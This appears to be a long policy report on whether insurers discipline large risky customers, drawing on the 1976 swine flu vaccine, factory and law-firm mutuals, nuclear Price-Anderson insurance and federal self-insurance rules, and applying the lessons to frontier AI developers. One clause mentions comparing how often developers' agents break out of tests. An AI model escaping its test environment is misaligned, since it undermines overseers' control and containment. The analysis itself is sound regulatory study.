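The manufacturers could have paid any claims themselves, but they refused to do so even temporarily. They kept making vaccine but did not bottle it. By late July about 100 million doses were sitting in vats, and each week of delay in bottling delayed the first vaccinations by at least a week.

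Many politicians thought the insurers were bluffing. At a hearing described in Neustadt and Fineberg's chapter *Legislation*, Congressman Henry Waxman suggested that the industry was using the threat of an epidemic to blackmail Americans into paying higher rates. Under pressure from Congress, the insurers proposed three ways of sharing the risk among themselves. Only one was a complete plan, and it was extremely expensive. The manufacturers showed interest anyway, but the plan's sponsors could not find enough insurers to take part. Nobody would cover losses above $12.5 million for each manufacturer. On 30 July the insurers repeated that they would not cover the vaccine on any terms.

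Congress was still reluctant to help until a deadly disease broke out among people who had attended an American Legion convention in Pennsylvania. For a few days it looked as though it might be swine flu. Laboratory tests soon ruled that out (the illness is now called Legionnaires' disease), but by then Congress was well advanced on a bill, and Ford signed it on 12 August.

The resulting law, U.S. Congress' *National Swine Flu Immunization Program of 1976* (1976), allowed injured people to claim only against the federal government. The government also took over the legal defence and could recover its costs from a negligent manufacturer. Congress barred manufacturers from profiting from the swine flu vaccine and required a consent form that explained the risks to each person. The insurers agreed to cover the manufacturers for negligence, a much smaller risk, and collected $8.5 million in premiums.

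Vaccination began on 1 October. Officials stopped it in mid-December because they found a strong statistical link between the vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, according to Chief Judge Stapleton in *Gaul v. United States* (1984). The insurers had mostly feared groundless claims, but the programme also led to serious ones, and the public had agreed to pay for both.

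For about seven weeks, the insurers' refusal stalled a vaccine programme that the president wanted. But it did not make the vaccine any safer, because the insurers wanted to avoid the risk altogether. The manufacturers also wanted to avoid it, and only the government badly wanted the vaccine, so the government took on the risk.

A frontier AI developer might react differently to losing its insurance. The drug companies could give up one vaccine and keep selling their other products. Anthropic or OpenAI would lose most of its revenue if it stopped selling its models, so it would be more likely to carry on without insurance. The vaccine case is more relevant to work that a government wants done urgently, such as building AI systems for national defence. A developer doing such work could say that it could not get insurance and ask the government to accept liability, and the government might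 agree without getting any extra safety in return.

### Factory mutuals

Mill owners in New England accepted far more discipline from insurers than BP or the drug companies did, largely because they owned the insurers. In 1835 Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island textile manufacturer, improved his mill to reduce the risk of fire and asked for a lower premium. His insurer refused, according to *Our history* by FM, the company that grew out of the mill owners' mutual insurers. Allen persuaded other careful mill owners to join him in insuring one another.

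Ordinary insurers at the time seem to have taken little interest in preventing fires. Atkinson (1900), in *The Prevention of Loss by Fire*, recalls asking the president of a prosperous Boston insurer in about 1850 whether he would cover cotton mills. The president said he would happily insure them "to burn up at a very low rate", but would not insure them against loss by fire at any rate. His company collapsed after the great Boston fire.

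Atkinson became president of one of the mutuals, the Boston Manufacturers Mutual, in 1878. Until then its inspections had been irregular, usually about once a year, shortly before a policy ended. He cancelled a large amount of insurance on mills that could not meet a proper safety standard, and replaced the annual visits with quarterly inspections that the mutuals organised together. New mills joined as others left, so the insurance the company wrote rose from $43 million in 1878 to $44.5 million the following year.

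Atkinson's largest demand was for automatic sprinklers. A few members had already installed them, but some of his fellow insurers doubted that they worked, and two firmly opposed them. He told these insurers that mills were becoming so large and so fast-running that the mutuals would fail without sprinklers, and that members must install them whatever the cost. The work took twenty years, with more than half of it done in the first ten. The mutuals also set up laboratories in 1886 to test sprinklers and other fire equipment, according to *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)*.

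Owners might agree to rules like this because they can save money if everyone follows them. Suppose 100 similar mills lose an average of $5,000 a year each to fire, and sprinklers costing $1,000 a year would reduce the loss to $2,000. An owner whose insurer charges every mill the same rate gets no discount for installing them. If all 100 owners belong to a mutual and install sprinklers, each saves $3,000 a year in premiums and is $2,000 better off after paying for the sprinklers.

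Members who own their insurer can still gain by cheating. A member who secretly goes without sprinklers saves $1,000. All 100 members share his mill's extra losses of $3,000 a year, so he pays only $30 of them. Even in a mutual with five members, he would pay only $600 and come out ahead. The mutual therefore needs inspectors who can catch him and a rule that lets the others expel him. The other 99 members have good reason to support both, since his extra losses cost them a total of $2,970 a year.

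An outside insurer that demands sprinklers has to convince suspicious customers that it is not just trying to increase its own profit. In a mutual, the savings go back to the members. Atkinson wrote that his hardest task was to overcome owners' hostility to insurers and convince them that the two had the same interests. After that, he could ask for much more than an outsider could.

When the mutuals began, an expelled mill owner would also have had to pay about a third more for insurance, because the mutuals charged about three-quarters of what other insurers did for the same property. At first, members also promised to contribute up to five times their yearly premium if losses were unusually high, which gave them a strong reason to care about the state of one another's mills. However, the mutuals Atkinson described never had to collect this money in the 50 years after 1850.

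The largest mills needed more cover than the mutuals could safely provide. In 1878 Atkinson's company, which took in $366,000 a year in premiums, would risk no more than $80,000 on a single property. The mutuals arranged for ordinary insurers to cover the rest at the same rate, so a big mill owner could accept a mutual's strict rules and still get cover from ordinary insurers.

Atkinson also writes that the mutuals at first refused to insure picker rooms, where machines opened and cleaned raw cotton and fires were very likely. He thought the owners had probably carried that risk themselves, and says they protected these rooms much better than the rest of the mill. He later calculated that fires destroyed a smaller share of the value of the picker buildings than of the main mills. The mutuals' refusal may have improved safety in these rooms as much as their inspections did elsewhere, because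 owners could lose their own money.

Atkinson ran one of these mutuals and was proud of it, so he isn't a neutral source. The mutuals also chose careful owners and dropped careless ones, which would have reduced their losses even if no member had changed anything. But the spread of sprinklers is good evidence that the mutuals influenced their members, who had to buy and install equipment that most had not chosen before.

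### Law-firm mutuals

Large American law firms have made a similar choice more recently. According to Baker and Swedloff's *Mutually Assured Protection Among Large U.S. Law Firms* (2017), nearly half of the country's top 200 firms belong to mutuals that insure them against malpractice claims. Members contribute capital and partners' time, and they disclose their finances, management, strategic plans and malpractice claims to an organisation they share with rivals. They do this even though ordinary insurers would cover them and ask for less.

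The largest of these mutuals is the Attorneys' Liability Assurance Society, or ALAS, which accepts firms with at least 35 lawyers. Baker and Swedloff (2015), in *Liability Insurer Data as a Window on Lawyers' Professional Liability*, report that it requires members to take measures to prevent claims and to let it manage every claim. Commercial insurers encourage such measures but do not require them, and usually let a large firm choose its own defence lawyer. One insurance executive described a prevention budget of $25,000 to $40,000 for a big firm that paid $1.5 million to $2 million in premiums. That is roughly 2 per cent of the premium, while boiler insurers spent about half of their premiums on inspection.

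ALAS also charges every firm the same price per lawyer for the same retention and policy limit, so a firm with an excellent record helps to pay for its less careful rivals. Senior brokers told Baker and Swedloff that many members could save as much as 30 per cent by leaving. The brokers may be exaggerating, since they would earn commission if those firms left. But if a firm paying $2 million a year could save 30 per cent and still stays, it must either value something about ALAS at more than $600,000 a year or be staying out of habit.

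Few firms leave ALAS. Its *Key Attributes of Our Mutual Company* reports a renewal rate of 98 to 100 per cent in each of 20 consecutive years.

ALAS attracts firms partly because it offers much more cover than a single commercial insurer. In 2014 it sold limits of up to $75 million for one claim and $150 million in total, while each commercial insurer typically offered a law firm no more than $10 million. A firm that left ALAS would have needed about 15 insurers to replace its full cover. Members that want more than ALAS offers buy it from commercial insurers, as the largest mill owners did.

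Lawyers also have more at stake personally than corporate directors do. Rick Swedloff notes in *How Law Firms Purchase Malpractice Insurance* (Temple Law, 2016) that partners may have much of their wealth in the firm. A malpractice suit can also damage their reputations in ways no insurer can put right. He and Baker found that many firms ask for advice on preventing claims. They particularly want to know how their record compares with their competitors' and what those competitors do differently.

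Another explanation from Baker and Swedloff is that lawyers value their independence. Lawyers expect whoever insures them to exercise some control over how they practise, and many would rather accept that control from other lawyers than from an insurance company. Peer pressure can therefore persuade them where an outsider's demands would not. A partner who might dismiss an insurer's advice as ignorant will find that harder to do if a rival firm already follows it.

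ALAS seldom expels members. Between 1992 and 2013 it refused to renew 21 firms, or about one a year. Expulsion may still be a real threat, even though many members could supposedly get cheaper cover elsewhere. Commercial insurers examine each law firm individually and would presumably want to know why ALAS had dropped it, so an expelled firm might have to pay more, even if one that left by choice might get the brokers' discount.

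It is less clear how much ALAS reduces malpractice. Its members' rate of serious claims per thousand lawyers has fallen since the 1990s, but Baker and Swedloff caution that ALAS may simply have better firms as members. People in the market also believe that its members' claims are broadly similar to those of other firms that would qualify for membership. If so, the measures ALAS requires may achieve little, or ordinary insurers may have copied the mutuals, so that firms outside the mutuals have improved too. Baker and Swedloff's 2017 article has some evidence that the mutuals improve ordinary insurers' behaviour.

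### Why some large customers accepted discipline

The mill owners and law partners were spending their own money and protecting their own property or reputations, whereas the corporate managers in Baker and Griffith's study were spending shareholders' money. AI developers fall in between, because some are still controlled by founders with much of their wealth in the company.

The mutuals' members had similar businesses and faced losses that the group could afford. A mill fire or a malpractice claim might ruin one member, but sharing the loss would cost each of the others only a modest amount. If BP had shared the cost of Deepwater Horizon equally with nine other oil companies, each would have owed more than $6 billion. Few companies would agree to that without a great deal of control over how their rivals drilled. A mutual of AI developers would face the same difficulty, with even fewer members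 to share the cost.

Mutuals asked for precautions that interfered relatively little with their members' business. Sprinklers protected a mill without slowing production, and a law firm can check for conflicts of interest without turning away most of its clients. Mutuals also had time to introduce precautions slowly. Atkinson needed 20 years to get sprinklers into every mill, whereas AI developers release new models every few months. A mutual might persuade developers to adopt better security or share information about accidents, but these cases give little reason to think it could make one hold back a valuable model.

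Without insurance, a mill owner had to bear the risk himself, and so did BP, but the vaccine manufacturers passed it to the government. An insurer's refusal to cover a company can make the company more careful only if it still has to pay for the harm it causes.

These customers could all choose their insurer, and most could have gone without insurance. Nuclear operators also insure one another through mutuals, but the law requires them to carry cover.

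### The problem with remembered cases

Five cases are too few to show how often insurers succeed with large customers, and these five are not a random sample. People remember BP's decision partly because of the Deepwater Horizon disaster. An oil company that insured itself the same way but never had a serious accident would be much less famous. The factory mutuals are well known partly because they lasted and their presidents wrote proud histories of them. A group of manufacturers that formed a mutual, quarrelled over the inspections and gave up after three years would probably have left few records.

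Trout says that supporters and critics of regulation by insurance have both tended to collect examples that suit them, and admits to having done the same. Trout tries to avoid this by working out in advance which conditions should help insurers, such as the kind of customer and the structure of the market. This is better than counting successes and failures, but the conditions will fit the famous cases well if a scholar draws them up after reading those cases.

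Baker and Griffith studied directors' insurance because economic theory predicted that insurers would supervise their customers there, not because of a famous disaster or success. They found little supervision, which is therefore stronger evidence about large corporate customers than BP's oil spill or the mill owners' sprinklers.

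## Nuclear power, where a few large operators must carry cover

Federal law requires the companies that run American nuclear power stations to carry insurance, so they cannot stop insuring their large losses as BP did. In practice, they all buy their cover from the same two insurers. Nuclear power is probably the closest precedent for frontier AI, because it has few operators, some of them are very rich, and a bad accident could cost far more than insurers can pay.

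### Why insurers offered too little cover

Until the 1950s nuclear technology belonged to the federal government. Congress then wanted private companies to build power stations, but electricity companies feared that one accident could ruin them, and insurers would not sell enough cover to reassure them. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) explain why insurers held back in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. Serious accidents would be rare but could be enormous, there were no past claims to base a price on, and there were too few reactors to spread the losses across.

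Premiums were also small compared with the possible claims. The whole industry paid $74 million for nuclear liability insurance between 1957 and 1975. A single claim for $60 million, the most that insurers offered in 1957, would have used up about four-fifths of that.

In 1956 insurers dealt with part of the problem by forming a pool in which each company took a fixed share of every policy. Together they could offer $60 million of cover, four times the most that any other American industry had been able to buy. A bad accident might still cost much more, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The Act committed the government to pay up to $500 million on top of the insurance and limited total liability for one accident to the combined $560 million.

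The Act also made scarce insurance go further. The operator's policy protects anyone else who might be liable for an accident, such as the company that built the reactor, so suppliers need less cover of their own. Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents because the Price-Anderson system covers them. Insurers therefore know roughly how much they could lose on one reactor. AI insurers lack that assurance. The new AI exclusions limit what they could lose on customers' policies, but no compulsory policy replaces the excluded cover.

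In 1975 Congress began to move the government's share of the risk onto the industry. Reactor owners had to promise to contribute money if an accident happened at any plant, and the government reduced its own commitment as the industry's total grew. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982, private cover passed $560 million and the government no longer had to provide cover for large reactors.

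### The layers of cover

Large reactors now have two layers of cover. The first is a liability policy with a limit of $500 million for each site. The average premium is about $1.5 million a year per site, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That is 0.3 per cent of the limit, at the bottom of the range Trout gives for technology companies' errors and omissions insurance.

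The Act requires owners to carry as much of this cover as private insurers will sell at a reasonable cost and on reasonable terms. A similar rule for AI could not require more insurance than anyone was willing to sell, but it would let insurers decide the amount. Nuclear insurers have been cautious, and they risk no more in real terms than they did at first, despite more than six decades with only one major accident. The first policy was for $60 million, or $546 million in 2019 dollars, which is more than today's $500 million.

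The second layer is the retrospective premium, which reactor owners must pay after an accident. If claims exceed $500 million, the owner of every large reactor owes an equal share of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. In July 2025 the NRC counted 95 reactors in this scheme, of which 94 were operating and one was a closed unit at San Onofre. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) adds that owners may have to pay a 5 per cent surcharge if the money runs short.

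| Layer | Who pays | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability policy | Insurers | One site | $0.50 billion |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of all 95 reactors | 95 × $158 million | $15.01 billion |
| Surcharge | Owners of all 95 reactors | 95 × $7.9 million | $0.75 billion |
| Limit on liability | | | $16.26 billion |

Insurers therefore provide only about 3 per cent of the money, and the owners promise the rest. The owners would pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, or about $2.3 billion across the whole industry, so a full payment would take more than six years. This limit protects the owners' finances, but some victims might have to wait.

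If claims exceeded the limit, Congress would have to decide whether to pay more, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from. Owners might have to pay more themselves. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in the accounts of the power company Constellation Energy, warns investors that Congress could raise the extra money from the nuclear industry.

No American accident has reached the second layer. The worst was at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, when part of a reactor core melted. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and claims and legal costs came to about $71 million. For the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, the Congressional Research Service cites media reports of more than $90 billion in damage to the public, and Arceneaux and colleagues put the total damage at over $200 billion. If a similar accident happened at three American reactors,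 the limit would rise from the figure in the table to about $47.8 billion, because owners would owe retrospective premiums for each reactor.

The rules are much lighter for small reactors. One proposed plant would have six 77-megawatt reactors, each below the Act's 100-megawatt threshold. Although the plant could produce 462 megawatts in total, under current rules it would need no more than $74 million of insurance and would owe no retrospective premiums. The government would pay claims above the insurance, up to a total of $560 million.

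### What the insurers do

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the pool that sells the liability policies, had 23 member companies in 2019. It sets a reactor's premium mainly by size and location, so a large reactor near a city costs more to insure than a small one in the countryside. ANI also gives owners a credit or an extra charge based on how their reactor's record of radioactive releases, abnormal events and regulatory compliance compares with those of the other reactors it insures.

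ANI's own engineers inspect plants regularly, and according to Trout, ANI shares their reports and recommendations with the owners. ANI's director of specialty risk engineering, interviewed by a broker in WTW's *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026), had worked at ANI for 15 years in engineering and fire protection. Frontier AI models have not existed for that long, so few people could have comparable experience inspecting them.

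ANI's prices probably do little to encourage safety. If it charged a badly run site 20 per cent more than average, the owner would pay an extra $300,000 a year. RTO Insider's *Constellation Stock Jumps off Reported $2.32B in 2025 Profit* (2026) gives Constellation's 2025 profit as $2.32 billion, or about $265,000 an hour. ANI also puts roughly three-quarters of premiums into a reserve for claims and returns part of that reserve ten years later. Owners have got back 62 per cent of the reserve premiums they paid from 1957 to 2008. But the refund depends on the whole industry's claims, so a careful owner shares most of the benefit of its care with the other owners.

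Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by power companies, covers damage to their nuclear plants and the cost of decontaminating them. The clean-up at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what the liability insurers paid. After that accident, the NRC began requiring owners to insure against such costs. The minimum cover is now $1.06 billion at each site, and NEIL is the only insurer that currently sells it.

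Constellation buys $1.5 billion of property insurance for each site, well above the required minimum. According to Constellation Energy's *Form 10-K*, outside investors held about $100.6 billion of its shares in June 2025. Even a company of that size may want insurance for an asset as expensive as a nuclear plant. NEIL's insurance can also cost less than the premiums, because NEIL returns money to members when losses are low. Constellation's share of the 2025 payment was about $114 million. After heavy losses, NEIL could instead demand up to $297 million a year from Constellation, but it has never collected such an extra premium from any member.

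NEIL and American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) also reinsure each other. In 2019 NEIL reinsured 27.1 per cent of the risk on ANI's liability policies, and ANI reinsures some of NEIL's property cover. Through NEIL, power companies therefore have their own money at stake even in the layer of liability cover that outside insurers sell.

NEIL requires its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after Three Mile Island to improve its own safety. INPO inspects plants and tells operators about good practices from elsewhere. A company that wanted to avoid these inspections would have to leave NEIL, and no one else sells the property cover it needs.

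The most striking penalty came from INPO, which is not an insurer. Trout, citing Rees's history of the organisation, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes a power company that ignored INPO's warnings. INPO took the exceptional step of sharing them with the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. There is no equally well-known case of ANI or NEIL cancelling a policy, or charging so much extra that an owner had to change its practices. The insurers may have settled such disputes privately, or owners may have given in early, as most boiler owners did.

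In theory, ANI has enormous leverage, because reactor owners must have cover and no rival can undercut its demands. But owners may be able to avoid those demands, because the U.S. Code (2018) lets them meet the first layer through self-insurance or other proof that they can pay, subject to the NRC's conditions. They must still take part in the second layer. Owners also only have to buy cover that is available on reasonable terms, so they could object to an extreme demand.

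This makes the first layer a financial-responsibility rule, so under Shavell's model the richest owners would not buy the policy. But every operator of a commercial nuclear power plant buys it, including Constellation. The low price is a likely reason. Going without it would save Constellation only about $1.5 million a year at an average site, before subtracting the lost refund, and Constellation would have to satisfy the NRC and handle its own claims. Rich AI developers might also accept a policy this cheap if it came with few requirements.

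### Whether the insurers made reactors safer

American reactors had been insured for two decades before Three Mile Island, so insurance was not enough to prevent a serious accident. After the accident, the NRC tightened its rules, the industry founded INPO, and owners saw how one company's mistake could turn the public against all of them. These changes make it hard to know how much of any later improvement was due to insurers.

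Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power*, follows the system from the 1950s to the present and treats it as a partnership between the government, private insurers and power companies. The three have worked together from the start, which makes this approach sensible but also makes it hard to tell from the history what insurers would have achieved without the regulator. Every large American reactor has the same kind of insurance, so there is no uninsured group to compare them with.

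Much of the insurers' influence also depends on the NRC. It requires owners to buy the cover, and ANI uses their regulatory record to set premiums. If reactors with low premiums turned out to be safer, that might only mean that ANI had noticed which ones the NRC already considered well run. When INPO wanted to pressure a company's managers, it went to the NRC as well as the board.

The evidence that INPO made a difference is stronger. Wolak and Taylor, who compare nuclear regulation with bank regulation, write that INPO provides comprehensive monitoring and strong incentives to reduce risk. Trout reports that Rees and others also found INPO very effective, and attributes the industry's success at regulating itself to peer pressure, dependence on the same public trust and the constant threat of government action. All three could exist without insurance. NEIL helps by requiring its members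 to join INPO, but most owners might have joined anyway, since the industry created INPO.

The second layer of cover gives owners another reason to want each other's reactors inspected. Suppose a company with one reactor has an accident that causes $10 billion of harm. Insurers pay the first $500 million, and reactor owners pay the remaining $9.5 billion, which is $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. The company responsible pays $100 million, or 1 per cent of the harm. Constellation's maximum share of the second layer is about $3.5 billion, equivalent to owning about 21 reactors, so it would pay about $2.1 billion for another company's accident.

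Yet this arrangement began in 1975, and the owners did not found INPO until after the accident four years later. Each reactor's share was much smaller then, about $5 million if 80 reactors and a $160 million policy were just enough to reach $560 million in 1982. Even so, the timing suggests that the accident did more than the shared liability to make owners police one another.

Arceneaux and colleagues report that insurers and other observers consider the Act effective at keeping cover available and stable. Some insurers left the pool after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and one left after Fukushima, but the pool later raised its limit both times. This is good evidence that the Act created a lasting insurance market, but not that insurers prevented accidents. ANI supplied much of the material for the report's chapter on insurance, so the chapter is not an independent judgement of ANI's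 work.

A list of repairs that ANI or NEIL demanded before the NRC or INPO did would be better evidence. Hartford Steam Boiler's records of condemned boilers were evidence of this kind. A change in federal rules might also provide some. In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed more flexible requirements for almost every stage of a reactor's life, including safety oversight. If the NRC drops a requirement but an insurer keeps it as a condition of cover, and owners still comply, the insurer will have had an effect of its own. On present evidence, insurers seem to have supported the regulator and INPO more than they led them.

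### Whether the liability cap is a subsidy

Critics object that the Act lets reactor owners impose a risk on the public without paying for it. Heyes argues in *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson* that the Act has largely removed individual operators' liability for damage outside their plants. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) adds that because all owners share the cost of an accident, none has a reason to consider the financial cost of dangers specific to its own plant or location.

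The second criticism is slightly overstated. ANI does charge more for a reactor near a large population, and an owner that has an accident may lose a very expensive plant. But the differences in premium are tiny compared with the harm a reactor could cause, and the owner's fear of losing its plant doesn't depend on how many people live nearby.

According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters of the Act reply that it gives victims a secure source of compensation and has cost taxpayers little. World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage* argues that governments act as insurers of last resort in every other industry too. However, free insurance is worth something even in years without a claim, so the low cost so far does not show that the protection has little value. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that one of the 95 reactors causes $100 billion of harm.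 About $84 billion of that would be above the limit, so the owners would avoid an average of $84 million a year in liability. That is nearly $900,000 per reactor, not much less than the $1.1 million premium for a single-reactor site's liability policy.

Trout has a better reply, based on the judgment-proof problem. If a power company worth $5 billion caused $100 billion of harm under unlimited liability, the victims would receive at most $5 billion. Under the Act, they could receive about $16 billion. A cap can therefore increase what victims get, as long as the law sets the cap well above what the company could pay and requires cover up to the cap.

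That condition does not hold for the richest operator. Constellation's shares were worth about six times the limit in 2025, and its contribution to the second layer cannot exceed $3.5 billion, even if the accident is at one of its plants. The shares would lose value after an accident, but Constellation might still be able to pay more than the Act requires. The cap is probably a subsidy for a company like this. A similar cap would protect Alphabet, or Anthropic with its $131 billion in cash, from losses they might otherwise have to pay. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make AI developers more careful, but the nuclear limit is only about a twelfth of that.

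The Act treats contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear facilities differently. The government pays their entire liability, so it tries to keep them careful through penalties. It can fine them for breaking safety rules, and their employees and directors can face criminal charges for doing so knowingly and wilfully.

### What carries over to AI developers

Licensing is the most important part of nuclear regulation that AI lacks. A power company cannot run a reactor without the NRC's permission, which makes the duty to carry cover enforceable. An American developer needs no comparable licence to train or release a frontier model. A law requiring insurance would need its own way to stop an uninsured developer, or at least a penalty large enough to matter to a company earning billions of dollars a month.

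Reactors are also easier to find and inspect than AI models. A reactor stays in one place for decades, and insurers can estimate how many people live near it and what their property is worth. A data centre stays in one place too, but a model running there can do damage anywhere in the world. If someone steals a copy of the model, the developer and its insurer may not know where the copy is or be able to switch it off.

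ANI can judge a reactor partly by comparing it with more than 90 others, most of which have run for many years. An insurer of frontier AI could still compare how the few developers protect their models from theft or how often their agents break out of tests, but it would have much less experience for judging which differences matter.

The nuclear industry's dependence on a shared reputation has a closer parallel in AI, since a disaster at one developer would probably hurt them all. But power companies have traditionally served separate regions, so they could tell one another about their mistakes without helping a competitor. AI developers compete for the same customers and might fear that an inspector would reveal their methods. The nuclear industry may be losing some of the advantage of separate markets. Wolak and Taylor warn that changes in the structure of the electricity industry have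 created new conflicts between public safety and companies' finances.

The largest AI developers are also much richer relative to the sums involved. Constellation's maximum contribution after an accident equals about a year and a half of its profit, though it would pay no more than $520 million in any year. Five developers could match the whole second layer by promising $3 billion each, which is about 2 per cent of Anthropic's cash. They could raise a large fund without much help from insurers, but such a small promise would give them little reason to police one another. To risk the same share of its market value as Constellation does, Anthropic would have to promise about $34 billion.

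## Effects of financial-responsibility rules in law and in data

American law lets the owner of a large reactor skip the first layer of insurance if it proves that it can pay for an accident itself, although no commercial operator does so. Ship owners, hazardous-waste companies, coal mining companies and rocket companies have a similar choice. A firm as rich as a frontier AI developer could meet many of these requirements by showing a regulator its accounts. If Congress copied such a rule for AI, insurers might gain no leverage over the richest developers.

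| | Ships | Hazardous-waste sites | Coal mines | Space launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | For a large double-hulled tanker, $2,800 per gross ton | $1 million per accident and $2 million a year, rising to $4 million and $8 million for sites such as landfills | The cost of restoring the land | The regulator's estimate of the probable loss, up to $500 million, plus up to $100 million for government property |
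| Accepted proof | Insurance, a guarantee, self-insurance, or another method the Coast Guard approves | Insurance, a financial test, a guarantee, a letter of credit, a surety bond or a trust fund | A surety bond, collateral or, if the state agrees, a self-bond | Insurance or another method that meets the same conditions |
| Self-insurance test | Net worth and working capital in the United States that each match the amount for the costliest ship | Tangible net worth of at least $10 million and six times the yearly amount, plus other financial tests | A credit rating of A, or minimum assets and certain ratios, with self-bonds limited to 25 per cent of tangible net worth | No fixed test |
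| Captive insurer | Not mentioned, but the Coast Guard must accept the insurer | Not mentioned in the federal rule, but some states have refused captives | Not mentioned, but a parent company may guarantee the self-bond | Not mentioned, but the insurer must have a recognised reputation |

### Ships and offshore oil

The Oil Pollution Act makes ship owners prove that they could pay for a spill in American waters. Under *33 CFR Part 138*, the owner of a double-hulled tanker of 100,000 gross tons must show the ability to pay $250 million for oil and $30 million for hazardous substances. The $280 million total is almost as much as OpenAI's reported cover for AI risks.

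An owner that wants to self-insure must have at least $280 million each in working capital and net worth. It can count only assets in the United States but must subtract its debts worldwide. The Coast Guard bases the requirement on whichever of the owner's ships requires the most money. An owner with ten tankers that each require $280 million therefore still needs only $280 million, even though two spills in one year could cost it $560 million.

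The Coast Guard can turn away, detain or seize a ship without a certificate. An insurer can withdraw its guarantee with 30 days' notice, which is a serious threat to an owner that has no other way to qualify. Victims can claim directly from the insurer, which may use only a few defences. These include the owner's wilful misconduct, but not the owner's failure to follow safety conditions in the policy. The rule protects victims but removes one of the insurer's usual ways to influence the owner, so the insurer has to rely on inspection and the threat of cancellation.

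Offshore oil companies that self-insure under the same Act must pass a different test every year, according to *How can I use self-insurance as OSFR evidence?* in the Code of Federal Regulations. One version of the test, in *What financial test procedures must I use*, limits self-insurance to the smaller of a tenth of the company's equity or a tenth of its buildings and equipment, adjusted for the share of its assets in the United States.

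The choice of formula could decide whether a rich AI developer that rents most of its computers has to deal with an insurer at all. Suppose a developer has $40 billion of equity but only $1 billion of buildings and equipment, all in the United States. Under the offshore rule, its equity alone would let it self-insure $4 billion, but its buildings and equipment would limit it to $100 million. The rule also has an alternative test, based on assets that are free of lenders' claims, which could allow more. Under the test for ships, the same developer might self-insure tens of billions.

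### Hazardous waste

*Liability requirements*, in the eCFR (the government's online copy of its regulations), requires operators of hazardous-waste sites to be able to compensate their neighbours for accidents, but the amounts are small. A landfill operator needs $8 million of coverage a year for sudden and gradual accidents combined. It can avoid buying insurance if it has a tangible net worth of at least $48 million (six times the coverage), enough assets in the United States, and either enough working capital or an investment-grade credit rating.

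A regulator can raise the required amount if a site is unusually dangerous. But a frontier AI developer with tens of billions of dollars would pass this test even if that amount were a hundred times larger.

The test relies on yearly accounts, which can be out of date. If a company's financial year ends in December and it becomes too poor to pass in January, it may not have to show that it has bought insurance until 90 days after the year ends. The public could therefore go almost 15 months without the protection the rule is meant to provide.

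Accounts can also make a company look weaker than it is. The federal regulation *40 CFR Part 264* offers a test for companies responsible for the long-term care of closed waste sites, in which a company must satisfy two of three ratios. One compares its income, before depreciation and similar charges, with its liabilities. A developer with a loss like Anthropic's in the first half of 2026 would fail that ratio, even though most of the loss involved no cash. It could still pass the test by satisfying the other two.

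A bigger problem is that a company can use the same assets to back several promises. Suppose a company has a net worth of $60 million and must pay for two $10 million clean-ups, one in Ohio and one in Texas. Officials in each region might count only their own clean-up and see a company worth six times what it owes, when it is worth only three times the total. The Inspector General of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warned in *Self-Insurance for Companies With Multiple Cleanup Liabilities Presents Financial and Environmental Risks* (2017) that a company could qualify for self-insurance this way, because regional staff did not have to check with one another.

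The EPA knew of 17 companies or other parties that were each self-insuring more than one site under its Superfund clean-up programme, for a total of 53 sites. It could not produce a similar count for its main hazardous-waste programme. When the EPA Office of Inspector General surveyed the agency's regional staff, 19 of the 27 who answered the question considered a lack of training and expertise a moderate or extreme obstacle to reviewing companies' financial promises.

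Regulators could have the same trouble with AI developers. A developer might pledge the same cash to an AI regulator, its data-centre landlords and customers it has promised uncapped indemnities, all of whom could demand payment after the same accident. Self-insurance also doesn't require the company to set the money aside. The Inspector General pointed out that the Forest Service and the Bureau of Land Management, which face similar clean-up costs on federal land, don't accept self-insurance.

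### Whether a captive counts

A company that cannot or does not want to use a financial test may try to satisfy the law with insurance from an insurer it owns (a captive). In its *EFAB Report on the Use of Captive Insurance as Financial Assurance Tool* (2007), the Environmental Financial Advisory Board, which advises the EPA, examined whether this should be allowed. It found that federal rules prescribed the wording of a policy but set no minimum financial strength for the insurer. The liability rule does require the insurer to be licensed, or eligible to sell specialist insurance, in at least one state.

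Thirteen states did not accept captives, and others imposed conditions that made them impractical. Their main objection was that a captive depends on the company it insures, so both may run out of money together. Insurance regulators from Vermont, which had the country's largest captive-licensing programme, replied that they examined a captive's finances as rigorously as an ordinary insurer's. They also had to approve any loan from a captive to its parent.

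Vermont's supervision would help, but a company can choose a captive licensed elsewhere. The board found that many captives were licensed in other countries and that no minimum standard applied everywhere.

The EPA's Inspector General concluded in *RCRA Financial Assurance for Closure and Post-Closure* (2001) that captive insurers did not provide adequate assurance. Four years later the same office reported finding no case in which a captive had failed to pay for a clean-up. That is mildly reassuring, but captives are most likely to fail when their parent companies do, so a record from years when the parents were healthy is weak evidence that captives would pay if a parent failed.

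Trout, who objects that a captive answers to the company it insures, would bar pure captives from satisfying an AI mandate.

### Space launches

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, already has to meet a financial-responsibility rule for its rockets. Before licensing a launch, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates how much damage the launch could plausibly do. The eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* defines this as the largest loss to outsiders with a probability of at least 1 in 10 million, with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 for damage to government property. The FAA then sets the amount of cover, but cannot require more than insurers will sell at a reasonable cost.

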